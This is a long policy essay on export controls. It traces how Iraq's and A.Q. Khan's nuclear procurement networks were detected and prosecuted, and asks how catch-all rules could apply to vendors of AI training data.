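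The most detailed figures for the network's size cover Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. UNMOVIC, a UN commission whose mandate covered these programmes, published the figures in *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005). More than 200 foreign suppliers provided critical equipment, technology or materials between the mid-1970s and 1990. About 80 branches of foreign banks handled the transactions, and dozens of shipping companies helped with deliveries. The figures do not cover the nuclear programme, although some suppliers, including H&H, served both missile and centrifuge projects.

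UNMOVIC also explains why Iraq could not hide everything. A purchase left records with suppliers, banks and shippers in several countries, as well as in Iraqi ministries. Even the truck drivers who delivered the goods were useful witnesses. Because Iraq did not know how much the inspectors had found out, it sometimes named suppliers they did not know about.

Inspectors traced original packaging to a company that had sold Iraq nutrients for growing bacteria. The company told them which types it had sold and how much. Inspectors used this information to press Iraq, which reluctantly disclosed parts of its biological weapons programme in 1995.

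Recognising the purchases in the 1980s would have been harder than the inspectors' work after the war. The inspectors already knew that Iraq had a weapons programme, could start from a machine in a particular building, and had the Security Council's authority to search sites and question staff. An analyst before the war would have had to pick out the same machine from the many that Iraq was buying for its oil industry and factories.

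### Were the lists too short, or was the information scattered?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group says Iraq's purchases went unrecognised because its controls left out too much. Iraq's chemical weapons programme offers a partial test of whether longer lists would have helped. From 1984, governments began to require licences for exports of chemicals that could be used to make these weapons. By the late 1980s, the programme was short of chemicals and production equipment. As controls spread to biological equipment, Iraq also failed to obtain the fermentation equipment it wanted for a germ weapons plant.

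But Iraq adapted to export controls by turning to countries where they were weaker and by buying through middlemen, who obtained more than 1,000 tons of chemical ingredients. For its biological programme, it took equipment from civilian facilities that had bought it legitimately. Longer lists of controlled goods would probably have delayed the nuclear programme too, without stopping it.

The other explanation is that the evidence existed but nobody put it together. This fits the iron orders well, because foundries, shippers and a European intermediary each knew only some of the facts. It also fits the employees who had suspicions, since what they knew would have been far more useful to an intelligence service.

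The failure to pool information does not fully explain the licensed exports. The US Commerce Department had thousands of facts about sales to Iraq in its files. In Germany, a single office had approved nearly all of the H&H machines. In an earlier case involving Pakistan, Boureston and Russell write, German foreign ministry officials passed on American intelligence about illegal transfers, but the economics ministry allowed the exports to continue. Pooling information would not have helped if the officials who received it were unwilling to refuse a sale.

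Short lists therefore explain only the sales that companies could make without asking anyone. Officials examined and approved other sales, relying on claims that nobody checked in Iraq. A better-informed office might have asked why Iraq needed so many machines for lamp-posts, but someone would still have had to visit the factory to see what they were making.

### The system of paired notices

On 27 March 1996 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1051, which required both Iraq and its suppliers' governments to report sales of listed items to a joint unit of the IAEA and the UN Special Commission, UNMOVIC's predecessor. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996) gives the resolution's text. While sanctions lasted, a separate committee continued to decide which sales could go ahead, and the reporting system was not meant to license exports.

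The rules are set out in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman* (1995). Before a shipment, each side had to identify the supplier, the goods, the recipient and the expected date. The joint unit gave each transaction its own number so that two different descriptions of the same goods could be matched. Take an invented sale of twelve valves to an Iraqi refinery:

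| Supplier's government reports | Iraq reports | What the inspectors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve valves | Twelve valves | Tag the valves on arrival and check that they are at the refinery |
| Twelve valves | Nothing | Ask Iraq why it did not report them, and look for them |
| Nothing | Twelve valves | Ask the supplier's government about the sale |
| Nothing | Nothing | Find the valves only through an inspection or other intelligence |

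If inspectors found a listed import that had not been reported as required, they were to presume strongly that Iraq had bought it for a prohibited purpose. Concealment was therefore evidence against Iraq, whereas an ordinary licensing official has to judge whether the stated use is believable. Inspectors could also find grounds for suspicion in matching notices if these added up to more equipment than Iraq's civilian industry needed.

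The system handled little trade at first. In a report covering about six months to April 1998, the United Nations (1998) counted some 50 transactions, most of them under the programme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods. Even so, the Special Commission said it would need significantly more resources to follow the procedures in full. Some supplier governments still did not understand which items they had to report.

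UNMOVIC later found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use its declared imports for prohibited weapons between 1996 and 1998. But inspectors found several purchases of listed items made outside the system. Iraq said its facilities had bought them from private traders on the "local market". During the system's first six months, inspectors also visited sites with several hundred pieces of undeclared dual-use equipment, according to the United Nations (1997). Some of this equipment may have been in Iraq for years, so the figure does not show how many new imports the notices missed.

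After the inspectors left in December 1998, supplier governments kept sending notices, but Iraq withheld its own until shortly before inspections resumed in November 2002. In the meantime, it imported at least 380 engines for a missile that UNMOVIC ruled prohibited in 2003. The UNMOVIC paper *Iraq's Procurement Activities* calls the notice system efficient but concedes that it became less effective without inspectors. UNMOVIC had helped to run the system it was judging, but the history supports its point about inspections, because comparing notices could not reveal a sale that neither side had reported.

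### Did the reforms go far enough?

Ian Stewart argues that the reforms after Iraq improved trade controls but were too limited to deal with the risks of nuclear trade in general. The reforms included the 1992 dual-use list and the Additional Protocol, but the new export controls came from voluntary agreements among like-minded states, not a treaty that bound every supplier.

Stewart attributes this mainly to the decision governments faced in 1995 over whether to extend the NPT. Those that wanted to make the treaty permanent put this goal ahead of other non-proliferation measures, including trade controls. They also had practical reasons for acting through a smaller group.

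Only 27 countries took part in the agreement on the dual-use list, a minister told the British Parliament (Hansard, 1992), so many possible suppliers had made no commitment to apply it. This was a serious gap, since Iraq had already moved its purchases to countries with weaker controls. But the group agreed the list within about a year of the war, and negotiating with every NPT member might have taken much longer or put the treaty's extension at risk.

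Resolution 1051 bound every supplier state but applied to only one buyer, Iraq. Russia's representative told the Security Council that the system "does not constitute a precedent", and Egypt supported the system despite concern that it had no time limit. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions when the Council imposed these terms. Other states would have had to accept the same reporting and inspections voluntarily, and the joint unit was already short of resources when monitoring Iraq alone.

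## What do catch-all controls ask of a seller, and could they bind a data vendor?

Many of the machines Iraq bought were on no control list, and even a longer list would have left something out. Governments adopted catch-all controls to fill this gap. Under these controls, whether an unlisted item needs a licence depends on what the seller knows about the buyer. A seller can supply an unlisted steel pipe to a brewery without a licence, but needs one if they know the pipe will go into a secret enrichment plant.

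The United States has had a catch-all control for nuclear uses since the early 1980s. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson 2000), a talk by a US Commerce Department official, explains that the department widened the control after finding that Iraq had used simple dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The wider rules, called the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, began in 1990–91. Germany introduced its own catch-all clause in 1990. In 2002 the Australia Group, which coordinates states' controls on chemical and biological exports, became the first multilateral export control group to adopt one, according to SIPRI.

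Catch-all controls also made shorter control lists easier to accept. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 but fewer than 13,000 in 1999, because the government had lifted controls on many goods as the Cold War ended. By 2000, more than 95 percent of American exports were unlisted. Nilsson presents the catch-all as a way to leave that trade unrestricted while stopping the few sales that would help a weapons programme.

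### Knowing, suspecting and being informed

American catch-all controls depend on what the seller knows. *The Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative* (Joyner, 2004) quotes the rule, which requires the exporters it covers to get a licence for any item they know will help to make nuclear explosives in certain listed countries. Similar clauses cover missiles and chemical and biological weapons. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2002), from the Commerce Department's export bureau (BXA), gives the nuclear version, which applies to anything the exporter "knows, or has reason to know" will be used, even indirectly, in nuclear weapons work. It also applies to items for reactors and fuel plants outside safeguards, and for enrichment plants whether or not inspectors visit them.

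The regulations define "know" to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more.

The European rule on knowledge is weaker. Under Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), an exporter who "is aware" that an unlisted item is intended for a forbidden use must notify the national authority, which then decides whether the sale needs a licence. The forbidden uses are:

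- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and missiles that can deliver them;
- military use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU illegally.

**The seller has grounds to suspect.** Article 4 also lets each EU country require a licence when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" that the items "are or may be intended" for one of these uses. This rule applies on less evidence than the awareness rule, and the intended use only has to be possible.

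**The government has informed the seller.** An EU exporter needs a licence once the authority tells it that the items are or may be intended for a forbidden use, whatever the exporter believes. American officials can impose the same requirement when they see an "unacceptable risk" of a forbidden use. Nilsson says exporters asked for this arrangement because they did not know which customers worried the government. Officials can inform exporters by sending a company an "is informed" letter or by publishing a customer's name and the restrictions on it.

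The first two triggers depend on what the seller has noticed. Under the third, the government has to find out about the problem itself and tell the seller. That could have helped with Iraq's iron orders only if an official had seen several of them.

A data vendor sells services as well as files, and the American rules on services are broader than the EU's. They forbid Americans to "perform any contract, service, or employment" knowing that it will directly assist a listed weapons activity. The EU regulation covers technical assistance only when it relates to listed items, although Sweden, Italy and Croatia have extended their controls to cover assistance with unlisted items, according to the National Law Review.

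### How a seller is supposed to find out

The Commerce Department publishes lists of warning signs it calls "red flags". Nilsson's example is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. The computer may be an ordinary product, but the seller should ask what a bakery needs it for before shipping it.

Sellers and governments also rely on the buyer's written assurances, known as end-user statements. Joyner describes Belgium's procedure, as it stood in 2004, for exports to countries outside NATO. The importing government had to promise not to re-export the goods without Belgian consent. That country's embassy checked the certificate to guard against forgery, and three months after the export, Belgium required proof of delivery. Such checks can expose a middleman who invents a customer, but they are less useful when a real government agency lies about its plans, as Syria may have done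 when it said its barite was for hospitals.

Joyner thinks the American rules give sellers too little guidance on how much checking is enough. They do not specify which facts should make a seller suspicious, or whether a small company must investigate as thoroughly as a multinational. He argues that their definition of knowledge could cover everything from deliberate wrongdoing to negligence, which leaves officials so much discretion that the rules might violate the constitutional right to due process. An "is informed" letter removes this uncertainty, but only for the customers or transactions it names.

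### How often governments use these controls

Joyner found that the Commerce Department had charged only a handful of exporters under the catch-all rules in the previous decade, and that almost all of those cases ended in settlements. He concluded that the rules' effectiveness was largely a matter for speculation. The small number of charges does not prove that the rules had little effect, since a cautious seller may apply for a licence or drop a sale, and neither would lead to a charge.

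Recent European figures are hard to interpret for a different reason. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says that in 2024 national authorities approved individual licences worth €3.2 billion for "other/non-listed items", 9 percent of the value of all individual licences. They also reported 487 refusals and 270 breaches of the rules. The refusals and breaches include listed goods, and the report does not break down the €3.2 billion by trigger, so we can't tell from these figures how often a seller came forward with a suspicion.

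In 2021 the EU added a catch-all control on unlisted surveillance tools that buyers might use to violate human rights, and SIPRI reports that governments have made only limited use of it.

Even within the EU, the triggers differ by country. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note on national measures in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists 15 member states that have adopted the "grounds for suspecting" trigger, along with two of Belgium's regions. Eleven member states have not adopted it, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. An Irish company with good reason to suspect its customer therefore needs a licence, while a German company with the same suspicion needs one only if it becomes aware of the forbidden use or the authorities inform it.

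Some of these differences arise because EU states make different goods and have different ties to the countries that buy them, so they judge the same sale differently (SIPRI 2021). They also vary in their political will and technical capacity to enforce the rules (SIPRI 2021). A buyer could exploit this by ordering from the country that checks sales least strictly, as Iraq did when controls elsewhere tightened.

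Governments can partly make up for these differences by sharing what they learn. The American export bureau has reported its catch-all refusals to other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so those governments can hear about a suspicious buyer even when the item is unlisted. The EU regulation's rules on sharing refusals also cover unlisted items.

### What the US government has done about AI

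Commerce applied its catch-all rules to AI training in May 2025. By then its export bureau was called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) identifies three activities that may need a licence:

- exporting advanced chips to a company, such as a cloud provider, that will use them to train AI models for a party headquartered in China or certain other countries;
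- transferring chips that are already abroad to a new user or use for the same purpose;
- providing support or services, as an American, that may assist such training.

The licence requirement applies when a company knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", or avoid information in order to escape the requirement.

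The third activity matters most for data vendors. BIS does not mention them, and most of the statement concerns chips. But the statement seems broad enough to cover an American vendor that wrote practice tasks for a Chinese military-intelligence model, knowing what the model was for, because that service would assist the model's training. A vendor that sold the same tasks for a commercial office assistant would not meet the condition, even if the assistant were a highly capable general agent.

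BIS can also restrict exports to foreign companies that help to train such models, even if they have broken no rule, by adding them to the Entity List. *Rescind and Replace* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that this could punish companies that did not know what the model was for.

In June 2026 the government used the informing trigger against Anthropic, an American AI developer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter that the Commerce Department sent the company on 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws.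 Anthropic said it could not block foreigners alone at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, but did not mention exemptions for Fable 5.

The department gave two legal grounds. One was its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was its power to inform a company that an export carries an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown raises several doubts:

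- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name one.
- The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreign people everywhere.
- The department had previously advised that remote use of software is not an export.

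An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal authority. Such cases may be hard to win. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), which predates the letter, argues that American courts generally uphold agencies' export decisions.

The letter shows how quickly the informing trigger can work, since the government did not have to write a list entry first. The trigger might suit data vendors better than it suited Anthropic, because a company that delivers custom tasks to a few customers can withhold one delivery without cutting off its other customers. But the government would have to know which delivery to stop.

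### Dagher's proposal for data vendors

*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) proposes rules specifically for data vendors. Dagher wants to stop American vendors from helping Chinese AI developers, which he says already buy from them. He would extend the Data Security Program, a set of Justice Department rules against selling Americans' personal data in bulk to China and other "countries of concern". A data broker that sells Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to a Chinese company can face civil or criminal penalties. President Biden ordered the programme in February 2024, and the department had written the regulation by April 2025.

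The present rule excludes "data that does not relate to an individual". A simulated office with invented emails and accounts contains no personal data, so a vendor can sell it to a Chinese developer without breaking the rule. Dagher wants the president to declare a national security emergency over the supply of AI development services to countries of concern, and to direct the Justice Department to restrict those services. The new rule would list the services it covered, including training environments and worked examples by experts.

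The department would also keep a list of Chinese developers to which vendors could not sell at all. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to establish two things:

1. who really owns the customer;
2. what model or product the data will train.

The vendor would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs. This is stricter than an ordinary catch-all control, which usually lets a seller that sees no warning signs go ahead with the sale.

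Dagher thinks vendors could manage these checks because each serves only a handful of well-known customers. In a hypothetical case where a check wrongly flagged one innocent customer in 20, a vendor with 40 customers would have about two to investigate, while a chatbot company with a million users would have 50,000. There are also few large sellers to supervise. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies have more than 75 percent of the market. Whistleblowers could help too, because existing law offers people who report violations of this kind 10 to 30 percent of the penalties.

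However, the well-known customers are the ones that buy openly. A developer on the banned list could order through a new company, but that company would stand out in such a small market. The developer could avoid this by asking an existing customer to pass the tasks on. Whistleblowers may not expose the arrangement, because a contractor who writes a single task may not know who bought it.

Of the two things a vendor must establish, the customer's ownership is also easier to check than its plans for the data. The vendor can search company registers and ask for proof of ownership, but it mostly has to trust what the customer says the data will train.

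Dagher would exempt open-source environments and data sets available to the general public. He wants to regulate services provided to a customer's specification, partly to avoid conflicts with free-speech law and with the Berman Amendment, which protects trade in "informational materials" from emergency economic restrictions. This could leave a gap for ready-made products, because a vendor might argue that an office environment it sells to any paying customer is available to the general public. The rule would have to specify whether such a product counts as publicly available. A court might also decide that tasks made up largely of documents and code are informational materials, even when a vendor makes them to order.

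Dagher accepts that some data will still reach China, but thinks raising the cost is worthwhile anyway. That standard is reasonable for slowing a competitor but less satisfactory for a tools-only limit, because a single project that gets the data could still build the forbidden agent. His rule also restricts buyers by their connection to particular countries, so an American developer could buy the same tasks to train a general agent.

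His two questions would still be useful under a tools-only limit. Lawmakers could require vendors to ask every customer both questions, but would have to define the forbidden use and specify what evidence a vendor should accept.

### An order from an unknown intermediary

Suppose a vendor receives an order for 3,000 office tasks. Each involves email, spreadsheets, purchasing and negotiation, and would take a skilled person about a day. The buyer is a reseller that registered two months ago. It offers to pay in advance and will not name its client.

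Today's catch-all rules would probably not require a licence, because nothing in the order points to weapons or military use. A hypothetical tools-only law could make training a general autonomous agent a forbidden use, copy the existing triggers and apply them to domestic sales as well as exports.

| Trigger | Does it apply to the order? | What the vendor must do if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor knows (American wording) | Not yet, but it could if the vendor avoids finding out more | Get a licence before delivering |
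| The vendor is aware (EU wording) | No, because the vendor has only suspicions | Notify the authority, which decides whether a licence is needed |
| The vendor has grounds to suspect | Probably | Get a licence before delivering |
| The government has informed the vendor | Only if officials have identified this reseller or order | Get a licence, whatever the vendor believes |

The gap between knowledge and suspicion can be large. Suppose that one buyer in 10,000 is a forbidden project, the same invented base rate as before, and that an order with all these features is 200 times as likely to come from such a project as from an ordinary buyer. The odds that the order comes from a forbidden project are then about 1 to 50, or about a 2 percent chance. That is far below a "high probability", but an official could reasonably call it grounds for suspicion.

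The vendor should therefore ask who the reseller's client is. If the reseller names an insurance company, and the insurer confirms it is training a claims assistant, the vendor has a plausible explanation for most of the order. The vendor should still ask why a claims assistant needs to practise purchasing. If the answer is satisfactory, the vendor could go ahead with the sale without a licence.

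If the reseller refuses to answer and the vendor delivers without asking further questions, officials could later treat the delivery as deliberate avoidance of the facts under the American wording. But AI developers often have commercial reasons to keep their training plans private, so the refusal is weaker evidence than it would be from someone ordering centrifuge parts. Under the EU's awareness trigger, the vendor would still not have to report anything.

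A buyer who split the order among several vendors would evade these triggers as well as a list's threshold, because even an honest vendor might have no grounds for suspicion.

A cautious vendor might turn the order down. Both the American and the EU triggers concern a sale that the seller makes or proposes to make, so a vendor that refused would not have to tell anyone. The reseller could then go to another vendor, which would know nothing about the first attempt. A tools-only law could close this gap by requiring vendors to report suspicious orders that they refuse. Officials could then inform the other vendors, which would need a licence to supply the reseller even if they believed its story.

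## How was the A.Q. Khan network exposed?

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built a procurement network in the 1970s to equip his country's uranium enrichment programme. From the 1980s he used many of the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Western intelligence services had watched him since his years in the Netherlands, but their governments did not shut down the sales until 2003 and 2004.

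### The designs leave the Netherlands

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, a Dutch engineering company that worked for Urenco, the enrichment consortium of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Within a week he visited Urenco's plant at Almelo without the necessary clearance, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). In September 1974 he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Late that year Urenco's Dutch partner gave him secret German centrifuge documents to translate, and he had 16 days alone with them.

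Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started work because he asked technical questions unrelated to his job. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defence research institute, also cites Frits Veerman, a technical photographer who worked with Khan. Veerman says that Khan asked him for pictures of centrifuges, and that he warned his superiors in 1975. That October, Khan reportedly asked suspicious questions at a trade show in Switzerland, and his employer, FDO, moved him off enrichment work because the Dutch authorities insisted. In December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers.

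This early evidence came from surveillance and a colleague's report. It showed that Khan was suspiciously interested in centrifuges, but did not yet reveal a programme that was buying them.

### What suppliers were asked for

Pakistan started buying centrifuge equipment before Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium asked a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters. Two other orders pointed more clearly to enrichment. Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in advanced centrifuges. The Dutch government asked the companies not to export the tubes, but no specific ban applied, and the companies did not want to lose such a large order. In Britain, an attempt to buy inverters with specifications that suited only enrichment centrifuges led to an investigation.

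These purchases were good evidence of a centrifuge plant and strengthened Western suspicions about Pakistan. In April 1979 the United States cut off aid after its intelligence services learned of Khan's plant at Kahuta. But the plant had first enriched uranium a year earlier, and most of the foreign orders had already gone through.

A Dutch court convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. The conviction was overturned in 1985 because he had never properly received a summons.

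### From buyer to seller

In the mid-1980s Khan began to order about twice as many components as Pakistan's programme needed. Western intelligence services reportedly noticed the extra orders but could not explain them. They believed that Khan was buying only for Pakistan, and Laufer writes that they completely missed his change from importer to exporter. The mistake is understandable, since the centrifuges at Kahuta kept breaking down and needed spares. Still, no other purchasing evidence from the period came as close to revealing his exports.

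Khan was already looking for customers. He met Libyan officials in January 1984 and offered them centrifuge technology, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya's past programme. Libya turned him down because it thought its industry could not do the work. Iran became his first major customer in 1987.

Some hints were public. From the late 1980s, Khan and his colleagues published technical papers with centrifuge details that Western governments kept secret. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) suggests that the papers may also have been advertisements. A reporter for the defence publisher Jane's said he had obtained a brochure of nuclear-related products from the stand of Khan's laboratory at an arms fair in Karachi in 2000. Pakistani intelligence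 denied that the brochure was genuine.

UN inspectors found a more direct sign in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected from Iraq. Documents at the son-in-law's farm included an Iraqi intelligence memo dated 6 October 1990. It said that a middleman who claimed to represent Khan had offered to sell Iraq a weapon design and help with enrichment. Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample. The memo gave inspectors written evidence that Khan might be selling as well as buying. But Pakistan denied the offer, and the IAEA had not settled the matter when its inspectors left Iraq in 1998.

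By the late 1990s intelligence agencies also had indications that Khan had helped Iran and North Korea. The North Korean case is still the least certain of the three, because North Korea has denied receiving centrifuges and inspectors have not been able to check.

Libya, meanwhile, had renewed contact with Khan's network. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, all of an older type. In September 2000 it received two of a more advanced type. It then ordered 5,000 of these and later raised the order to 10,000. Each machine has about 100 different components, so the network had to find or make roughly a million parts.

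### Informants and a factory in Malaysia

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, according to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, later said of Khan in a speech quoted in TIME's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*, "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms."

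Accounts differ on how the CIA got inside the network. According to Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025), retired CIA officer James Lawler says his teams set up front companies that posed as suppliers and waited for traffickers to approach them. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, writes that the CIA pressured the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers, into working for it, most likely in 2003. According to other reports, one of the sons, Urs, was already helping the CIA some years earlier. TIME reported, based on one unnamed Libyan source, that the informant was B.S.A. Tahir, the Sri Lankan businessman who organised the network's deals from Dubai.

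People inside the network, whoever they were, could tell the CIA where goods were going. Suppliers usually could not. For example, in December 2001 Tahir signed a $13 million contract with the Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) for 25,000 aluminium components. Shipments to Dubai began a year later. Malaysian police concluded that the factory's staff thought they were making parts for Dubai's gas industry and had no way of knowing otherwise. American officials reportedly doubted this.

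SCOPE made only stationary parts, about 15 percent of the components meant for Libya, and workshops in other countries made the rest. Its employees therefore had much less evidence of the buyer's purpose than the companies that sold Iraq machine tools with fixtures for rotor tubes. A data vendor that wrote only the email tasks for a general agent would be in a similar position.

Malaysia's authorities were not checking for nuclear exports either. The country did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its police held that it had no obligation to look into exports, even of items with only nuclear uses.

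### The BBC China

By early 2003 the British and American governments had enough evidence to decide to shut the network down. On 4 October a German-owned ship, the BBC China, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy on its way from Dubai to Libya. Officials took off five containers with thousands of centrifuge components, the fourth shipment from the SCOPE factory. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, cites an account in which the authorities gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted.

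The CIA probably learned little new about Khan from the seizure, but it gave Britain and the United States proof of what the network was doing. They could now show that proof to other governments without revealing all of their informants and methods, and use it to press Libya to give up its weapons programme.

Even so, their information about this one ship was incomplete. The search missed centrifuge parts made in Turkey that the BBC China was also carrying. The parts reached Libya in March 2004, after Libya had changed its policy, and Libya reported them to the IAEA and the United States.

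### What the customers admitted

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003 and recognised a Dutch design with distinctive changes. They also found traces of highly enriched uranium. Iran denied enriching uranium to that level, so it had to explain the traces. After holding back for months, it disclosed in October 2003 that it had foreign suppliers. It said the uranium had arrived on second-hand equipment, which pointed to Pakistan.

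The inspectors' findings and Iran's admission gave the IAEA evidence that didn't depend on the CIA's informants. Khan seems to have understood the danger. He had reportedly written to his Iranian customers, urging them to destroy some facilities and to tell the IAEA that their Pakistani contacts were dead.

Libya renounced its weapons programme on 19 December 2003 and was much more forthcoming. It gave inspectors access to equipment, people and details of its payments, and the IAEA traced the components and equipment for the large order to 13 countries. But Libya's first account to the agency, which said it had turned to Khan in 1995, was incomplete. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* explains that Libya revised its timeline after members of the network gave the IAEA information that conflicted with this account. The revised history begins with the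 meeting in 1984.

In early 2004 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, that the United States would go public about Khan within weeks. Pakistan detained Khan. On 4 February he confessed on television and said that no government official had authorised his sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, but he remained under house arrest.

The confession confirmed that the sales had happened but added few details. Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question Khan and passed on only written questions from the IAEA. His claim to have acted alone is doubtful, since he exported large amounts of equipment from a laboratory under military security. In 2008 he withdrew the confession, saying he had not made it of his own free will.

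### Did purchases give the network away?

The Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box* (2004) argues that Khan's clients brought him down, first through Iran's disclosure and then through the "torrent of information" from Libya. Tenet and Lawler credit the CIA, but both are former CIA officials and may be biased in its favor.

The order of events supports the intelligence account. The United States and Britain had decided to act before either customer admitted anything, and if the authorities did have the container numbers, someone with inside knowledge must have supplied them. Libya gave up its programme after the two governments confronted it with what they knew, so its disclosures resulted partly from the intelligence work, although negotiations had begun before the seizure.

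Iran's disclosure, by contrast, was set off by an opposition group and the IAEA's inspectors, and it would probably have led to Pakistan even without the interception of the BBC China. The IAEA's board had already passed a resolution in September 2003 urging other countries, meaning chiefly Pakistan, to help explain Iran's purchases. So intelligence work found the network, and the customers' admissions made it much harder for Pakistan to deny.

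Ordinary procurement monitoring played a smaller part in exposing the network. It helped reveal in the 1970s that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant, and in the 1980s it detected the double orders, which analysts misread.

Procurement monitoring also worked well in one later case. Ernst Piffl, a German supplier convicted in 1998, had begun helping German intelligence track Pakistan's purchases. Although this came out at his trial, Khan's side kept sending his company orders until 2001. From the correspondence, the Germans learned that a Dutch middleman would arrange one of the deliveries. They intercepted that delivery and found ball bearings that exactly matched the Urenco design Khan had taken 25 years earlier. This showed what Pakistan was buying but did not expose the sales to Libya.

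In none of these accounts was the Malaysian factory found through trade records or a worried supplier. Lawler's front companies did depend on traffickers having to come to them for goods, but the CIA was then acting as a supplier itself, which is much more intrusive than asking real suppliers for their records.

The IAEA set up its unit to analyse pooled trade records only after the network had collapsed, so the history is not a fair test of what those records could have done.

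### Why governments waited

Almost thirty years passed between the first Dutch suspicions and Khan's arrest, partly because American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep watching him. European and American intelligence officials have said that he could visit the Netherlands freely in the 1980s because the CIA hoped to learn about his methods and contacts.

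The United States also put other aims ahead of stopping Khan. It restored aid to Pakistan after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and after September 2001 it needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Albright and Hinderstein blame successive American governments for these priorities, and they also blame Pakistan's leaders, who routinely denied everything. Khan was a national hero and ran the programme that made the country's bomb material, so moving against him was risky for any Pakistani government.

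American officials had trouble answering the denials because they were unwilling or unable to show enough of their evidence. Musharraf has said he long suspected Khan but received no proof from the United States until autumn 2003. Pakistan had investigated Khan in 2000, when its intelligence service raided a plane he had chartered to North Korea and found nothing. It removed him from his laboratory in 2001.

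Waiting had advantages for investigators, because acting could alert the network. After news of the BBC China seizure came out, its members are thought to have destroyed important evidence. But Khan supplied Iran and Libya while governments were watching him, and Albright and Hinderstein think Iran would probably not have been able to enrich uranium in centrifuges without his help. Governments could have acted on the Iraqi memo in 1995, when they had been gathering information on Khan for about twenty years and Libya had not yet received its first centrifuges.

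### Charges, sentences and new rules

In March 2006 the head of the IAEA said that the agency had found 30 companies in 30 countries with links to the network. Far fewer people faced trial. Breivik and Toft counted about fifteen people charged in eight countries by February 2007. In Pakistan, the authorities had questioned around twenty people connected to Khan and prosecuted none. The main cases outside Pakistan then stood as follows:

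| Person | Accusation | Result by February 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainer Vollmerich | Falsifying end-user documents for goods sent from Germany to Pakistan | Just over seven years in prison |
| Ernst Piffl | Exporting centrifuge parts from Germany to Pakistan | Almost four years in prison |
| Henk Slebos | Exporting dual-use items from the Netherlands to Pakistan | Four months in prison and a large fine, under appeal |
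| Abu Siddiqui | Exporting metallurgical equipment from Britain to Pakistan | A suspended sentence and a small fine |
| Gotthard Lerch | Trying to supply Libya with workshop components | Trial in Germany had to start again |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Making enrichment equipment for Libya in South Africa | Awaiting trial |
| Friedrich, Urs and Marco Tinner | Supplying centrifuge parts through the network | Awaiting trial in Switzerland |

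All the prison sentences in the table were for exports to Pakistan. The cases about Libya were harder to conclude because the evidence was spread over several countries, which often did not share it. Even intelligence that was good enough to stop a ship did not necessarily reach a court. Four governments had not answered German requests for legal help in the Lerch case, and the Swiss had asked the United States for information without success.

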